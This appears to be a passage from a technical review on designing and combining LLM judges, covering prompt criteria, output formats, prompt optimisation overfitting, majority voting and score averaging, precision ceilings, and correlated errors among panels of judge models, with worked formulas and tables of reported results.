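The worst combinations did worse than giving every essay the average mark. At A and C, the worst prompts had neither a rubric nor any information about the marks, so Claude had no way to know how strictly the university graded. The best prompts at both included the mark distribution and the warning. But more information didn't always help. The worst prompt at B included the full rubric and the distribution, while the best at C had no rubric.

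The part of the prompt that mattered most also depended on the model. The detail of the criteria explained 57% of the variation between prompts for Gemini, and the scoring method explained 35% for GPT-5.4. For Claude, the scoring method explained 32% and the information about marks 24%. These shares are very uncertain because there were only 27 prompts per model (the interval for Gemini runs from 29% to 78%), but they are a good reason to retest a prompt before using it with another model.

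The table overstates what a better prompt alone can do, because the best and worst results at each university come from different models and Corsi and colleagues picked those results using the same essays they measured them on. They set aside another 611 essays for a later test.

For best-of-N selection, the judge therefore mainly needs information about what makes one response better than another. To reproduce human grades, it also needs information about how strict the graders are, which a few real grades or their distribution can provide.

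### Output format

Restricting the answers a judge can give can make it more accurate. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked judges which of two texts was closer in style to a reference text. With the original prompt, the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B was right 37.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because it could answer "both" or "none". When they allowed only the two texts as answers, accuracy rose to 51.0%.

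Changing the format produced a large gain, but the judge's accuracy was still about what guessing would give. The new format made the judge choose but did not make it better at recognising style. An automatic prompt optimiser raised the original prompt's accuracy to 47.2% and left the two-option prompt at 50.6%. GPT-4.1 scored 81.5% on the same task, so the smaller model was limited mostly by its ability.

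*Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) compared formats on a much larger scale. The researchers combined 80 prompts with seven open-weight models, four temperatures and two ways of handling the order of responses to make 4,480 judges, then checked which choices were most common among the 100 judges that agreed best with human voters. The output format mattered almost as much as the model. Asking for a score from 0 to 10 for each of the two responses worked best, ahead of asking only for the winner or for a degree of preference. Adding an example helped large models but confused small ones.

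Prompts that worked well on one model usually worked well on the others, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.94. This seems to conflict with the essay results, but these prompts differed mainly in what the judge had to write, and a complicated format is probably hard for many models. The effect of criteria and marking conventions depends more on how each model grades by default. The models in the search date from 2024, so today's judges may do better with the formats that failed.

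### Reasoning before the score

A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the score can't influence it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports six rounds of work on a judge that rated the quality of 54 code directories. Four rounds of changes to the instructions brought no improvement, and then moving the explanation ahead of the score gave the best result of the series.

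| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score cap for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added verification steps | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score cap for subscription leaks | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before score | 28 | 0.57 |

The last change added five exact matches, or 9.3 percentage points. This is fairly weak evidence, because the test had only 54 items and people labeled only 15 of them. A model tuned to imitate the human scores labeled the other 39.

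In the larger search by Salinas and colleagues, asking for an explanation made judges worse, even though the explanation came before the scores. Wahi's judge always wrote an explanation and only the order changed, while Salinas and colleagues compared judges that wrote one with judges that didn't. In the essay study, the best prompt used direct scoring at two universities and deliberation at the third.

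If a prompt asks for an explanation, the explanation should come before the score, which takes no extra work. Whether to ask for one at all is worth testing. The order probably matters less for models that already reason before they reply.

### Automatic prompt search

Developers can also have a program refine the prompt by writing new versions, testing them on labelled items and keeping the best. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried this with DSPy, an open-source library for optimising prompts. They used 250 labelled responses and let the program change either the instruction alone or the instruction plus three or five worked examples. They then tested the resulting prompts on questions not used in the optimisation.

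Prompt refinement raised precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, by an average of 3.8 points compared with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The largest gain was 9 points, on the mathematics set MATH500. The average uses the best optimised judge, so it may slightly overstate the gain.

A gain in precision isn't necessarily an equal gain in accuracy. The new prompts worked mainly by making the judges reject more responses, which can include more correct ones. This is often worthwhile in best-of-N selection. With 100 responses, rejecting some correct ones does little harm, while accepting a wrong one can mean getting the question wrong. Someone grading students or filtering a live product might not want such strict judges.

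When Saad-Falcon and colleagues increased the labeled training data from 1% to 16% of each dataset, precision rose by an average of only 3.2 points, or about 0.8 points for each doubling of the labels. On one other dataset, MMLU College, precision hardly changed.

More computation didn't reliably help either. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 set-ups for repeated prompt optimisation on two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4, which rated chatbot conversations from 1 to 5. With Gemma, a medium-sized search that adds rules and examples to the prompt used about 18.7 million tokens (pieces of text) and reached a mean error of 0.5 points. A larger version used 26.3 million and did no better. Running two optimisers one after the other gave the best result for GPT-5.4-nano, an error of about 0.48, but several other combinations that used a lot of computation were no more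 accurate than ones that used less.

Progress is slow partly because an instruction written to fix one error also applies to every other item. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) counts the items that each round of optimisation fixed and broke. In 9 of 20 rounds, the new prompt broke more of the items used to look for errors than it fixed, and in 6 it lowered accuracy on separate validation items. On competition mathematics with GPT-4.1 mini, validation accuracy rose from 62.5% to 68.8% in the first of three rounds, then fell to 65.6% in the second and 59.4% in the third.

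These prompts were for solving problems, but the same thing can happen with prompts for judging answers. In Wahi's second to fifth rounds, each new rule targeted a real weakness, such as leniency or a type of memory leak, but the number of exact matches stayed between 23 and 25.

### Picking the best prompt by luck

Suppose a developer has 200 labelled items and 20 prompts, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. On 200 items, the standard error of a prompt's measured accuracy is

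√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

Some of the prompts will score above 80% by luck and others below. If their errors are independent, the best of 20 will on average score 1.87 standard errors above the true value, at about 85.3%. The developer seems to have gained five points, but the chosen prompt is no better than the others.

In practice the errors are correlated, because all the prompts face the same items and a hard item is hard under most of them. With a correlation of 0.5, the false gain falls to 3.7 points. The table shows how it depends on the number of prompts and labels:

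| Equally good prompts tried | False gain, 200 labels | False gain, 800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |

(All figures assume a true accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.5.)

Such false gains are as large as most of the real ones in this section. The gain from criteria in Lail and Markham's experiment is more trustworthy than a similar gain from a search, because they wrote the criteria in advance and tested them on more than 1,700 questions. Li and colleagues instead reduced the risk of a false gain by testing their criteria on another benchmark.

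Wahi's judge shows what can happen without such precautions. With a prompt tuned on 15 directories, it matched the labels on 80% of those 15 but only 51.9% of all 54. If the 54 include the 15, as the description of the labels suggests, the judge matched only about 41% of the others. Some of the drop may come from the labels, since people scored the 15 and a model scored the rest.

The usual protection is a second set of labelled items that plays no part in the search. Developers should use it only once, because picking the best of several prompts on it would bring back the same problem. In *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, the researchers optimised a separate judge prompt for each of nine criteria, keeping the version with the lowest error for each. They then ran the chosen prompts again with new random seeds, on both the training cases and separate validation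 cases, and compared them with the initial prompt, with no guidance, and with always giving the median training score. The last comparison is useful because a judge can get a low error just by giving typical scores.

Salinas and colleagues searched through thousands of judges, chose their best large one on 3,548 comparisons, and tested it on 3,000 new ones. It agreed with human voters 49% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, because ties count as a third possible answer. In the same work, Qwen2.5-72B with a default prompt reached 50% on 6,500 comparisons from the same dataset. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the items differ and the search also tried to keep costs down. Still, the search doesn't seem to have found a judge much more accurate than a large model with a reasonable prompt.

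### When the items change

A held-out set protects against luck, but it usually comes from the same source as the tuning set. Kleinkop and colleagues tested what happens when the source changes. Their judges rated a stream of 500 items, received the human rating after each one, and got a new prompt at six scheduled points. After item 214, the distribution of human ratings changed abruptly. For one type of change, the table shows the percentage reduction in error relative to the original prompt. A negative number means the optimised prompt was worse.

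| Judge and method | Before the change | Just after | After the next update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rewriting the rubric | 58.0 | −12.1 | 10.8 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, evolving the prompt, then choosing examples | 50.6 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 4, rewriting the rubric | 59.2 | −11.0 | 16.0 | 38.6 |
| Gemma 4, choosing examples | 39.7 | 39.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |

The rewritten rubrics had the largest gains before the change but were worse than no optimisation just after it. They probably reflected which ratings were common in the early items as well as what deserves each rating. Choosing examples gained less at first but held up much better on Gemma. On GPT-5.4-nano, a small search for examples was also fairly steady, but its gain never exceeded about 11%. Each figure is the median of only three runs, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

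Kleinkop and colleagues tested three types of change. In all three, every method again beat the original prompt by the end, though most by less than before the change. Updating the prompt when recent errors rose, rather than on a schedule, usually helped. The most responsive version of rubric rewriting reduced the error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47. This approach requires a steady supply of human ratings. The experiment provided one immediately for every item, which few real products could do.

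### What the model cannot check

Good criteria don't help much if the judge can't apply them. For precise instruction following, Lail and Markham added a sentence telling the judge to check every explicit constraint in the user's request, which is what the domain tests. With one call, GPT-5.4's accuracy went from 34.0% to 32.1%, well within chance. With eight calls and the same sentence, GPT-5.4 reached 48.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 68.1%. Since both had the same instructions, the 19-point difference comes from the models.

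The same limit applies to generative reward models, which can read criteria but may not be able to apply them. Changing the standard of a discriminative reward model usually means retraining it, though Saad-Falcon and colleagues leave open whether prompt optimisation could help. Jia and colleagues found that an untrained judge using criteria written for each pair beat trained judges, which is some evidence that supplying criteria at the time of judging can compete with training.

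## What repeated queries to one model can and cannot fix

Asking one model the same question several times and taking the majority answer removes random errors but not consistent ones. Most of the benefit usually comes from the first two or three extra calls. More calls can make a judge less accurate, because on items it usually gets wrong, the majority answer is wrong almost every time.

### The limit of voting

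Suppose a judge is right about item i with probability pᵢ on each call, and its calls are independent. The expected accuracy of a single call is the mean of the pᵢ. A majority vote over three calls is right about the item with probability

3pᵢ² − 2pᵢ³

This is higher than pᵢ if pᵢ is above one half and lower if pᵢ is below one half. More votes move it further in the same direction. With unlimited votes, the judge is right on every item with pᵢ above one half and wrong on every item with pᵢ below one half, so its accuracy is the share of items with pᵢ above one half.

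For example, a judge might be right 90% of the time on 70 out of 100 items and 30% of the time on the other 30.

| Votes | Accuracy on the 70 | Accuracy on the 30 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 74.3% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 9.9% | 72.9% |
| 13 | 100.0% | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy is highest with three votes here. As more votes are added, accuracy on the 70 easier items soon levels off, while accuracy on the other 30 keeps falling. With thirteen votes, overall accuracy is slightly lower than with one.

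A developer doesn't know the pᵢ, and estimating each of them would take many calls per item. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that two calls per item can be enough to tell whether voting helps. The developer runs the judge twice on items with known answers and counts how often both calls are right, both are wrong, or only one is right. If only one call is right more than twice as often as both are wrong, a majority vote of three calls is more accurate than a single call, whatever the individual pᵢ are.

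In the example, exactly one call is right 25.2% of the time and both are wrong 15.4% of the time, so the test gives no guarantee. With these figures, Liu's formulas give a range of 70.7% to 80.2% for the accuracy of three votes, and an almost useless range of 46.8% to 97.2% for unlimited votes. Two calls can therefore help judge whether a third is worthwhile, but not what a large number would do. Liu also found a case where a model that was less accurate than another on a single call became more accurate after voting, so developers should compare judges at the number of calls they plan to use.

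Real judges seem to give stable verdicts on some items and unstable verdicts on others. For each of 29 questions, Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models to choose between the same two responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the calls went against the majority verdict for that question. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge, 8 of the 29 questions were above 20%. It took a majority vote over 11 calls to match the 50-call verdict 95% of the time. This measures only stability, because a judge can consistently choose the wrong response.

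With more than two possible verdicts, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among the others. But *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that when the majority answer from repeated sampling is wrong, the wrong samples tend to concentrate on the same answer, and that this kind of bias persists when a model evaluates its own work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) concludes that for judges that check an agent's work against a list of requirements, voting over repeated calls to one model mainly reduces sampling noise.

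### Averaging scores instead of voting

Developers who use a verifier to select responses often average its scores instead of taking a vote, and the two methods have different limits. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *FUSE*, which presents a method for weighting different verifiers without labels, that averaging identical calls is redundant. If an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, a judge that accepts correct responses 60% of the time gives them an expected score of 0.6, whether it is called once or its scores are averaged over fifty calls. Averaging also leaves the expected score of wrong responses unchanged, so balanced accuracy calculated from these expected scores stays the same.

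The argument is correct, but Lee and colleagues note that balanced accuracy does not determine how often the verifier selects the correct response. The table shows three invented pairs, each with one correct and one wrong response. The judge evaluates the two responses separately, and a coin toss breaks ties.

| Correct response accepted | Wrong response accepted | Right choice, one call each | Right choice, unlimited votes | Right choice, unlimited calls averaged |
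|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of calls | 40% of calls | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of calls | 60% of calls | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% of calls | 70% of calls | 45% | 50% | 0% |

When the judge accepts the right response on 80% of calls and the wrong one on 60%, a majority vote accepts both, and one is chosen at random. Averaging the verdicts keeps the difference between 0.8 and 0.6, so it always picks the right response. When the judge accepts the wrong response more often than the right one, averaging picks the wrong one every time.

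The limit of averaging is therefore the share of questions on which the correct response has the highest average score, whether that average is above or below one half. This makes averaging the better choice for ranking responses, particularly with a lenient judge that accepts most of them.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that calling a strong verifier five times typically selected answers no better than calling it once. Lee and colleagues use their argument to explain this result, but the argument alone doesn't predict it, since selection can improve a lot while balanced accuracy stays the same. A more likely explanation is that the strong verifier rarely changed its verdict, so there was little noise for the extra calls to remove.

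### Eight calls on RewardBench 2

Lail and Markham measured the effect of averaging one to eight ratings per response on three OpenAI judges.

| Calls averaged | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.3% | 64.8% | 71.7% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 73.0% | 77.3% |
| 3 | 65.4% | 74.8% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 69.6% | 77.1% | 80.1% |
| 8 | 71.4% | 79.2% | 81.5% |

Each model got a little over two thirds of its gain by the third call. The smaller models gained more (19.1 points for nano, compared with 9.8 for the full model) but stayed less accurate than the full model. Nano with eight calls was about as accurate as the full model with one.

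The smaller models are still good value. Lail and Markham requested all eight ratings in one API call, so they paid for the input only once. Eight ratings from the mini model cost 1.2 times as much as one from the full model, and eight from the full model cost 5 times as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also improved, from 72.3% to 82.7%, so the gain isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

Repeated calls made the mini model agree with the full model more often, but not always. With one call, the mini model picked the same winner as the eight-call full model on 65.1% of questions. Agreement rose to 77.5% with five calls and 78.7% with eight, so it was levelling off. The remaining disagreement could come from systematic differences between the models or from leftover noise, which the experiment can't separate.

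### How much of the gain comes from ties

Lail and Markham counted ties as errors, so the gain from averaging looks larger than it would be in best-of-N selection. Single whole-number ratings often tie, but the average of eight can take 73 values instead of 10. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, ties for first place fell from 20.4% of the questions to 4.5%.

A system that has to return one response would pick at random from the tied ones. Let c be the probability that this pick is correct, and assume it is the same for one call and eight. The tie rate fell by 15.9 points, so the gain from eight calls becomes

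9.8 − 15.9c points

The largest possible c is one half, which would mean that every tie was between exactly two responses and included the correct one. Random tie-breaking would then raise the single-call score to 81.9% and the eight-call score to about 83.8%, leaving a gain of about 2 points, a lower bound under this assumption. Some ties surely involved three responses or only wrong ones, so the true gain is between 2 and 9.8 points. If c were one third, the gain would be 4.5 points.

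Results at different temperatures also suggest that ties matter a lot. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but single-call accuracy was only slightly higher there (72.5%) than at the normal setting of 1 (71.7%), which suggests that randomness isn't the main problem with a single call. With eight calls, accuracy rose to 81.5% at the normal setting but only 77.1% at temperature zero, probably because nearly identical ratings still tie after averaging, while more varied ones reveal small preferences that a single whole number hides.

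Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Haldar and Hockenmaier found that turning sampling off lowered balanced accuracy, while a majority vote over three sampled runs beat the expected accuracy of a single run. Temperature zero did make Yagubyan's two judges more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate. Disagreement fell from 13.3% to 2.8% of calls for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other.

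Lail and Markham's headline gain of 13.5 points is the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight calls and added criteria and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one call and no criteria. The main results don't include a single-call score for Haiku, so readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from repeating the call and how much from changing the model. When the model stayed the same, criteria and eight calls together raised the score by 11.9 points on GPT-5.4 and 11.1 on Sonnet.

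The gain may also have been larger because the judges' reasoning was switched off. If a judge reasons at length before giving a rating, its ratings may already vary less at random, which would leave less variation for repeated calls to remove. Lail and Markham raise this possibility but did not test it.

### Spending extra calls only on doubtful cases

Lail and Markham tried to save money by using GPT-5.4 mini first and the full model where the mini model's ratings varied most, but none of the three versions they tested was worthwhile. The idea was to avoid making eight calls for every item if most need only one or two.

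One version replaced the mini model's score with the full model's whenever the variation passed a threshold. This seldom changed which of the four responses ranked first unless it replaced nearly all the scores. Another version blended the two models' scores according to the variation. It reached 83.2% on the full dataset but only 80.2% on questions kept out of the tuning, against 81.5% for eight calls to the full model alone. There were only about 340 of those held-out questions, so the difference could easily be chance, but the blend cost more.

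The last version used the variation to decide how many times to call the full model. It averaged at most two calls per response and scored 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while eight calls to the mini model scored 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost.

Variation across repeated calls is a weak sign of error. When a question the mini model judged wrongly was compared with one it judged correctly, the wrongly judged question had the higher variation only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This would happen if many of the errors are systematic, because a judge that makes the same mistake on every call shows no variation. Extra calls on doubtful items, which Yagubyan recommends for close comparisons, can still stabilise the results, but they miss errors the judge makes consistently.

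### The precision ceiling

Many systems use a judge to accept or reject responses and then return one of the accepted ones. Generating more responses can't take such a system past a certain success rate, which Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives exactly. Let p be the probability that a generated response is correct, t the judge's true positive rate (the share of correct responses it accepts) and f its false positive rate. If the system picks at random from the accepted responses, its success rate on a question approaches

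tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The ceiling is the precision of the judge's acceptances, meaning the share of accepted responses that are correct. Suppose 20% of responses are correct (p = 0.2), and the judge accepts 90% of correct responses (t = 0.9) and 10% of incorrect ones (f = 0.1). It then accepts 26% of all responses, 18% that are correct and 8% that are not, so the ceiling is 18/26, or 69%. With 16 responses, there is a 97% chance that at least one is correct, but the system returns a correct one only 68.7% of the time, and another thousand responses would raise that by only half a percentage point.

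Requiring two acceptances can raise the ceiling, depending on how often the second call repeats the first call's mistakes:

| Rule | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One acceptance | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Two acceptances, independent calls | 81% | 1% | 95% |
| Two acceptances, wrong response passes again half the time | 81% | 5% | 80% |
| Two acceptances, second call always repeats the first | 90% | 10% | 69% |

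The stricter rule also rejects more correct responses, so it needs more responses to choose from. Independent double-checking lowers success from 18% to 16% when there is one response per question, but raises it from 69% to 90% when there are 16.

A second call to the same model is rarely independent in this sense, because some wrong responses are persuasive enough to pass nearly every time. Repeating the query filters out wrong responses that pass only by luck, but it leaves the persuasive ones.

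A majority vote lowers the ceiling when it increases the acceptance of wrong responses by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of responses are correct, and the judge always accepts 90% of those and never accepts the other 10%. Among the wrong responses, 60% have a 75% chance of passing each call, and the rest have a 5% chance. One call gives a ceiling of 56%. An unlimited majority vote lowers it to 50%, because the wrong responses with a 75% chance of passing one call now always pass. Requiring two acceptances out of two raises it to 64%.

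Iyengar also tested majority votes on real verdicts from eight LLM judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On the mathematics set MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. The success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

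Each of these calls went to a judge drawn at random from the eight, so the votes were more varied than those from repeated calls to one model would be. Repeated calls to a single judge would therefore probably gain less on GPQA, and the lack of a gain on MATH-500 is even more discouraging. Extra calls also leave less money for generating answers. When a judge call costs as much as an answer, always making nine calls was 1.7 points worse than the best split of the budget on MATH-500 and 3.8 points worse on GPQA. Always making one call was 0.1 points worse on MATH-500 and 2.6 points worse on GPQA.

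### Voting within a generative reward model

Training can make a verifier's repeated assessments more useful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model with 27 billion parameters, for this purpose in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. The model writes principles suited to the responses it is judging, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. Training rewarded it for giving the best response the highest score.

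The DeepSeek team combined several assessments by adding up the scores. They shuffled the responses before each assessment so that a preference for a response's position would tend to average out. Shuffling is useful for any judge that sees several responses at once, because it makes a systematic error more like noise.

The table gives average results over several reward-model benchmarks for verifiers built on the same base model, Gemma-2-27B. In the "Greedy" column, the model makes one assessment, always choosing the most likely next word. The other columns use random sampling.

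| Verifier | Greedy | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge baseline | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| CLoud (critique, then a numerical score) | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with a filter | – | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

DeepSeek-GRM gained 2.7 points from eight samples, compared with 0.6 for the LLM judge. Part of DeepSeek-GRM's gain only makes up for accuracy lost to random sampling. Compared with a single greedy assessment, it gained 0.7 points with eight samples and 1.1 with 32. The LLM judge with eight samples was slightly worse than its greedy assessment. Most of DeepSeek-GRM's gain over greedy assessment came from the original RewardBench, where 32 samples raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.5%. On the other three benchmarks in the average, accuracy rose by 0.6 points or less.

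CLoud gained almost nothing from repeated queries because its score barely changed even when the critique before it changed a lot. Repeated queries can help only if the scores vary.

The filter is a second reward model, trained to predict whether an assessment is right. It kept the better half of the assessments, which added 1.8 points to the result with 32 samples. This was more than the gain from using 32 samples instead of a single greedy assessment. The filter has its own weights and learned from labelled data, so it adds information that more samples from DeepSeek-GRM would not.

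The DeepSeek experiments broke ties at random so, unlike on RewardBench 2, the scoring rule did not inflate these gains. The gains are closer to the lower end of the estimate for GPT-5.4, although the benchmarks and models are too different for a direct comparison.

### Judges that reason

Judges that reason before answering still benefit from repeated queries, up to a point. In *Rating Roulette*, a vote over three runs of DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen 3 was more accurate than the best of the three runs. These are 2025 models, but *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer ones, along with a clear limit.

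They had models score their own answers and measured how often a wrong answer was ranked level with or above a correct one. If this happens to a particular pair with probability e, they split the error into two parts:

e = e² + e(1 − e)

The first part is the bias and the second is the variance. If the model always ranks a pair wrongly, the error is all bias. If it ranks a pair wrongly 30% of the time, the bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, and averaging more calls would remove both.

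The tests used GPT-OSS-20B with medium reasoning and Qwen3.5-4B without extended reasoning, on mathematics, code and puzzles. As the models scored their answers more times, the variance kept falling, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias makes up 91% to 99% of the ranking error as the number of calls grows. The definition almost guarantees a high share, because with enough calls nearly every pair is ranked either always correctly or always incorrectly, so the amount of remaining error is more informative. With 128 candidate answers, the best scoring method levelled off on average 14.3 points below the share of questions for which a correct answer was available.

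The same thing happened with a much stronger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line work, and then compared its own attempts. The share of tasks for which it chose a successful attempt levelled off about 9 points below the share that at least one attempt had solved. The model compared summaries of the attempts, so details missing from the summaries may explain some of the gap.

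These experiments also show that the design of the calls matters. Buvanesh and colleagues got better results by scoring answers in random groups of four, redrawn each round, than by scoring each answer alone. On mathematics and puzzles, the best accuracy with groups was 2 to 7 points higher than with the strongest alternative, and groups matched that alternative's accuracy at 17% to 41% lower cost. Comparing answers side by side reduced bias as well as variance, whereas repeating the same isolated question would not reduce bias as readily. Groups of eight increased the bias on code, perhaps because comparing that many programs at once is harder.

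Repetition also helped during a search, when the model scores unfinished solutions and the system drops the weakest. Scoring each one three times instead of once raised final accuracy by 2 to 6 points. A mistake at that stage is serious because the system cannot recover a good solution after dropping it.

None of these changes removed the remaining bias. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues reduced this bias for Qwen3.5-4B by having other models judge its answers.

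## How many independent votes a panel of different models contains

A different model can correct errors that one model repeats on every call, unless it makes the same errors, and LLM judges share many of their errors. In the largest studies so far, panels of 9 and 32 judges each carried about as much information as two independent judges. Replacing judges that duplicate each other helps more than enlarging the panel. A few hundred labelled items are enough to check whether another model would add much.

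### From the jury theorem to effective votes

The case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors err independently and all have the same chance of being right, above one half, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the jury grows. On yes-or-no questions, nine independent jurors who are each right 68% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 87% of the time.

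Repeated calls to one model are not independent votes, because the model tends to err on the same items each time. Votes from different models are not independent either if the models tend to err on the same items as each other. The correlation r between two judges' errors measures this overlap, with each judge's result on an item recorded as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of items. If r is 0.39, both are wrong on 17%, so when one judge errs, the other errs 57% of the time.

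The correlation determines how much averaging helps. If each of n judges has error variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average contains n variance terms and n(n − 1) covariance terms:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of effective votes:

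effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this approaches 1/r, so a panel with an average correlation of 0.4 can never exceed 2.5 effective votes.

| Mean error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | 32 judges | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
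| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The formula gives the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies trading signals from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, points out that the correlations between pairs don't determine how often three voters are right together. For example, three judges could each be right half the time, with no correlation between any two. Their majority would be right 75% of the time if the number of correct judges were always even (zero or two), but only 25% of the time if it were always odd (one or three).

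In less contrived, real panels, a high error correlation is still a bad sign. The three trading models had an error correlation of 0.96, which is equivalent to 1.03 effective votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, roughly the accuracy of one of the models alone. Three independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

### Nine judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations for nine LLM judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, from seven model families. In the main task, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. Kohli drew 1,000 items equally from those with low, medium and high annotator disagreement.

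The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.391:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes

All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had erred independently at the same rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and all nine wrong on none. Unanimous verdicts were wrong about one time in eleven.

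Fewer than half of the annotators chose the "correct" label on 22 of the 51 shared failures, so those failures are debatable. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Kohli estimated that ten randomly drawn human labels contain 5.8 effective votes on the full set.

The result was similar on two other language-inference datasets and on the original RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses:

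| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main task) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

For the last column, Kohli simulated votes that matched each judge's error rates but were independent of the other judges' votes. On the language-inference sets, the simulation also accounted for how much people disagreed about each item.

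The panel never clearly beat its best member, and on SNLI it was 6.5 points worse. But identifying the best member takes labelled data, and choosing it on the test items slightly overstates its accuracy. The average judge on MNLI was right 67.5% of the time, 4.5 points less than the panel, so a developer without labels still gains something from a panel.

### What did not make the judges more independent

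Kohli found that rewording the instruction, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 had almost no effect on the panel's number of effective votes, which ranged from 2.15 to 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. All nine judges received the same new prompt in each test, so giving each judge a different prompt might still make their errors overlap less.

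Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. On MNLI, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and the least correlated was Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, at 0.16. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the resulting panel of seven had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for panels of that size, and the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

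Methods that weight the judges by their estimated accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel. Removing a judge sometimes worked better. The panel was 1.3 points more accurate without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors largely duplicated those of Claude and GPT-4o.

### Thirty-two judges

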